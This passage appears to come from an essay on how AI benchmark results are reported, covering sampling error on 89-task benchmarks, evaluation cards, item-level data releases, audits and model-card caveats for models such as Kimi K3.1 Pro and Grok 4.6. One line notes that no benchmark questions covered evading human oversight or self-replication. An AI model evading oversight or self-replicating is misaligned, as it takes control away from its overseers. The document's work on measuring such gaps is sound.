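Even the narrowest claim can mislead. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. Readers would notice this if the evaluation report gave a do-nothing agent's score next to the model's. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no figure for how far markers agreed beyond chance. He chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower.

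The writer also has to explain what counts as a failure. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives zero to coding attempts that failed because of the testing system. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has 32 tasks, gives zero to three Claude Opus 5.5 runs that the provider's safety system stopped. If the model would have succeeded in all three, the zeros lowered its score by 9.4 points. The rule is reasonable because a stopped agent does no work, but readers need to know about it to judge how well the model can speed up programs.

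A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its score covers. *BenchBrowser*, a tool for searching benchmark items, finds far fewer items for programming in Go than in Python, so a "programming" score may mostly reflect Python. Coding benchmarks also give agents different amounts of help. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), SWE-bench Verified supplies the original problem report without hints, while FeatureBench adds hints to most tasks.

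A buyer can sometimes skip a rung, as a school can if it tests a model on its own pupils' homework.

### Which claims each view accepts

People who see good items as fair samples would accept all four claims, as long as the items fairly represent whatever the claim covers. Harding and Sharadin would also want some variants for their test of whether a model is trying. Once the model passed that test, a report could name the capability.

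Sceptics accept claims about the items tested and about new items of the same form, although Goodman's riddle shows that even a claim about new items depends on a belief about which tasks are alike. They accept broader claims only if somebody has tested the other forms. Raji and colleagues could accept a claim about real use if the use were narrow and the benchmark tested it directly.

On the third view, a report can make any of the claims if the evidence supports it, though Borsboom would also want to know that differences in the capability caused the differences in scores.

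In practice, the two views differ on who has to do the extra testing. On the fair-sample view, a developer can base a broad claim on well-chosen items until a critic finds something wrong with them. The sceptics would make the developer test the other forms before making that claim. Their rule is better for published reports. Removing the answer options from atmospheric science problems lowered scores by 20 points or more, even after a correction for guessing, and a developer can usually run such a test more easily than its readers.

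### Rewriting one score

Moonshot AI advertises its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Kimi website as having "major advances in coding". In Qin and colleagues' evaluation, the model scored 83.8% on the original DeepSWE tasks. It scored 68.0% on MaxxBench's changed versions.

The original sentence omits the name of the benchmark, who ran it and how many attempts the model had. Readers might also think that the model solved 83.8% of the tasks, but that would be 74.6 tasks. The figure is an average over attempts. Together, the two scores support this statement:

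Qin and colleagues tested Kimi K3.1 Pro four times on each of 89 DeepSWE coding tasks, and it succeeded in 83.8% of attempts. On versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code, it succeeded in 68.0% of attempts (two per task). Its score on the original tasks therefore overstates how well it did on the changed ones. The drop may have occurred because the model was familiar with the originals, because the changed tasks were harder, or both.

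The last sentence is essential because, without it, many readers would take 68.0% to be the model's real coding ability with memorisation removed, and nobody has shown that it is.

This statement stays near the bottom of the ladder. The changed tasks provide some evidence about new items, but they are new versions of old tasks rather than a random sample of programming work in general. They also keep the same form, with the agent editing code and tests checking the result, so the two scores don't show whether the model could review a colleague's code or explain a bug to a customer.

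DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell by 13.3 points on the same tasks, while K3.1 Pro's fell by 15.8. Chance could easily produce this 2.5-point difference, so it doesn't show that K3.1 Pro had overfitted more. A report could say that K3.1 Pro scored higher on both versions, by 8.0 and 5.5 points.

### The sampling error for 89 tasks

With one attempt at each task, the sampling-error formula from the two-digit addition example gives a standard error for the original tasks of

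√(0.838 × 0.162/89) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 points. For the changed tasks it is 4.9 points. The usual 95% intervals, which extend about two standard errors either way, run from 76% to 91% and from 58% to 78%.

Repeated attempts make the error smaller, but we can't work out by how much from the average alone. If the model had an 83.8% chance of solving every original task, four attempts at each would be as informative as single attempts at 356 tasks, and the standard error would be 2.0 points. If the model instead always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the extra attempts would add nothing and the error would stay at 3.9 points. The real figure is probably in between.

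These errors apply to a claim about new tasks if the 89 tasks are like a random sample of such tasks. A claim about only the 89 original tasks has a smaller error, at most 2.0 points, because the only source of error is random variation between attempts.

Differences of a few points between models mean little on a benchmark of this size. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also has 89 tasks, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) treats at least six of its top ten agents as tied. But the tokens those six typically used per run differed by a factor of 7.3, which might matter more to a buyer than their scores.

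### Why the difference needs results for each task

The two standard errors aren't enough to work out the standard error of the 15.8-point drop, because both scores come from related tasks. A task so hard that the model fails both versions lowers both scores but doesn't affect the difference. The standard error of the drop therefore depends on how often the model solves one version of a task but not the other.

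To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model made one attempt at each version and solved 75 original tasks and 61 changed ones. If n is the number of tasks, b the number on which it solved only the original and c the number on which it solved only the changed version, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Two invented sets of results show how much this matters.

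| | Solved only the original | Solved only the changed version | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every success on a changed task follows a success on the original | 14 | 0 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 8 to 23 |
| Success on one version says almost nothing about the other | 24 | 10 | 15.7 | 6.3 | 3 to 28 |

Both sets of results give the same two scores, so readers who see only those scores can't tell which interval is right. Even with the larger standard error, the drop is two and a half standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But most users would care a great deal about a true drop of 28 points and hardly at all about one of 3.

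When a model attempts each task several times, the tester can subtract its success rate on the changed version of each task from its rate on the original. The standard error of the mean difference is then the standard deviation of the 89 differences divided by √89.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports how many tasks each model in a pair won. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 split 28 tasks, 17 to 11, and their scores differ by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 5.9. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 split 59 tasks, 30 to 29. Their scores differ by only 0.4 points, but the interval is wider, from −5.6 to 6.2.

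### Evaluation Cards

Several recent proposals would make reports disclose more, though they would help with different claims. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run, so that readers can trace a score to its source. For example, the record for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the score is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

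Each card also has four signals, which cover whether somebody else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources or setups agree. A summary version puts the warnings into plain language for policymakers and other nontechnical readers.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they checked for only two settings, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum output length. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

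These figures cover only what the databases contain, and developers may have published some of the settings elsewhere. The model card *Kimi K3*, for K3.1 Pro's predecessor, gives the reasoning effort and temperature in its footnotes. But readers can't easily compare hundreds of models if they have to search footnotes for the settings.

A completed card for K3.1 Pro would supply most of what the original sentence left out, but it would directly support only the claim about these items. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score doesn't measure rigour. Their warning about conflicting scores uses a fixed 5% threshold and doesn't account for sampling error, so two careful tests on 89 tasks could trigger it by chance.

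### Releasing responses to each item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and asks evaluators to publish every item, the model's response, the test conditions and the marks. To show that this is feasible, the researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

One of their analyses found a pattern that an average score can hide. bAbI Task 15 is a set of items meant to test basic deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must answer what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and nearly all those with the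 answers "mouse" or "cat" were in the third.

The deduction is the same whichever animal is the answer, so a test of deduction alone shouldn't produce these groups. Some models apparently tend to name particular animals, perhaps because wolves seem frightening. This shows that the score depends partly on something other than deduction, but not that the models can't deduce. Nobody could have discovered this dependence from the models' average scores.

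K3.1 Pro's results for each task would let anyone calculate the error in the drop. Its solutions would be even more useful, because they would show how the model failed on the changed tasks.

Marking answers only as right or wrong can also lose useful information. In 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the tests compare a quantity, such as the running time of a database query, with a threshold and then discard the measurement. A solution that barely passes therefore gets the same credit as one that is ten times faster.

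### Audit trails

Readers can use an item-level release to look for faults themselves and an audit trail to learn what others have already found. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a score for that part too.

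He would apply this to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. Outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain means the model is better at software engineering. Ganhotra also complains that when OpenAI announced that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, it didn't publish the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, others couldn't recalculate scores on the sound tasks.

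In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released a corrected version, 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The old scores were therefore still a reasonable basis for choosing between those agents, but not for saying how much of the work they could do.

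An audit can fix a benchmark's tasks without ruling out memorisation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks and stopped agents from looking up the fixes during the test. It acknowledges that models may still remember fixes from training, because the public projects are older than the models. A report that cites the new version can say that its marking is better, but still needs separate evidence about memorisation.

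### Scope and expiry dates

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score should state its scope, its strength as evidence and a date after which somebody should repeat the test. The scope would include the kind of task, the language, the class of model and the date. Evidence from crowd workers might be valid for weeks, and evidence from a controlled study with people for months. After that, readers should treat the result as uncertain but not disproved.

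The scope statement is the most useful part of this proposal because it rules out overclaiming in advance. Expiry dates make less sense for some scores. If a developer releases a model and never changes it, items that leak later can't enter its training data, so its score remains true of that model and those items. A leak matters for later models that take the same test, so the expiry date should usually apply to the benchmark. A score needs its own date if the developer keeps updating the model under the same name, or if people want to use the model for different work.

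Terminal-Bench already does something like this by using version numbers. Its makers removed eight tasks for version 4.0. The latest models always solved two of them, models refused another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The makers also fixed 19 tasks. A drop from 80% on version 3 to 75% on version 4 therefore doesn't show that a model got worse.

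Gilda and Gilda also want to cap how much trust a report can place in each kind of evidence, with a limit of 0.70 for grades given by a language model. This limit is poorly supported. They base it partly on a finding that models' explanations of their own reasoning were faithful only 25% to 39% of the time, which doesn't measure how well a model can compare an answer with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that even a small model could make this comparison very accurately on mathematics problems.

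They have a better argument about averages. If a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality, its average of 0.79 hides how weak it is on factuality. They want evaluators to report how the scores were combined, and suggest using the lowest one when safety is at stake. On one HELM leaderboard of 54 models, no model was in both the top five by average and the top five by lowest score. But some of those lowest scores were BLEU scores for translation, and a BLEU score of 0.26 doesn't mean 26% correct, so part of the change in ranking may come from comparing unlike scales.

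### Official guidance and a recent model card

Governments have also begun to advise on benchmark reports. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can still choose how to word their claims.

An evaluation report should also list the important capabilities that nobody tested. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A report could describe every score correctly and still give a regulator no information about these capabilities.

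*Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) describes two very different Terminal-Bench scores for xAI's model. The model card gives 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while a widely repeated figure of about 88% comes from Artificial Analysis, which used version 2.1. The scores are compatible because the two versions contain different tasks, but one of them looks like a mistake if a report omits the version number.

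The card compares Grok's 26.0% with 43.5% for Opus 5 and 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and Grok ran at "high", so the table may overstate how far Grok trails. The effect of the setting could be small, since on another benchmark, CursorBench 3.2, Grok scored 69.9% at "high" and 70.8% at the next setting up. But Cursor ran CursorBench, and xAI had trained Grok on data from Cursor users' work. Grok may therefore have been trained on more tasks like these than the other models were, which makes its CursorBench score weaker evidence of how it would do on other tasks.

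According to Owen, xAI disclosed all of this in footnotes, and almost nobody who repeated the scores mentioned it. By the standard of the ladder, the card gives good support for claims about these items under these conditions, but its main table encourages readers to compare the models more broadly.

### Leaks, unread caveats and cost

The strongest reason not to publish items is that future models may train on them. Publishing successful responses is riskier because they contain working solutions. Supporters of item-level release reply that developers can filter out items they know about and that outsiders can check whether they did. This only partly addresses the problem, because filters miss paraphrases and some developers may not want to filter.

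Partial release is better. The supporters themselves suggest keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before publishing. Evaluators can also publish each task's result under an anonymous number. To calculate the error on K3.1 Pro's drop, readers need only 89 rows with two success rates each, not the task descriptions. But anonymous results wouldn't have revealed the problem with the frightened animals, so someone independent should be able to read the private items.

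The Grok example supports the objection that people ignore caveats, so adding more footnotes would probably not help. A better solution is to put the limit in the same sentence as the score. "83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on changed versions" is short enough for a headline, and a journalist who copies it will copy the warning too. Some people will still shorten the sentence to quote only the higher number.

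Extra tests can cost very little. In the study of tied agents, rerunning 13 Terminal-Bench tasks three times with each of four models cost about $115 at list prices, or 74 cents per run. At that rate, running 89 changed tasks twice would cost about $130 per model. Longer tasks and more expensive models could cost far more, and people still have to write the variants and check that they are fair. Publishing results for each task is cheaper because the evaluator already has them, although someone has to convert and check the files.

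A small team that can't afford variants of the benchmark items can still publish its score as a claim about those items alone. A large developer that wants to tell customers its model is good at software engineering can reasonably be expected to pay for testing that claim.
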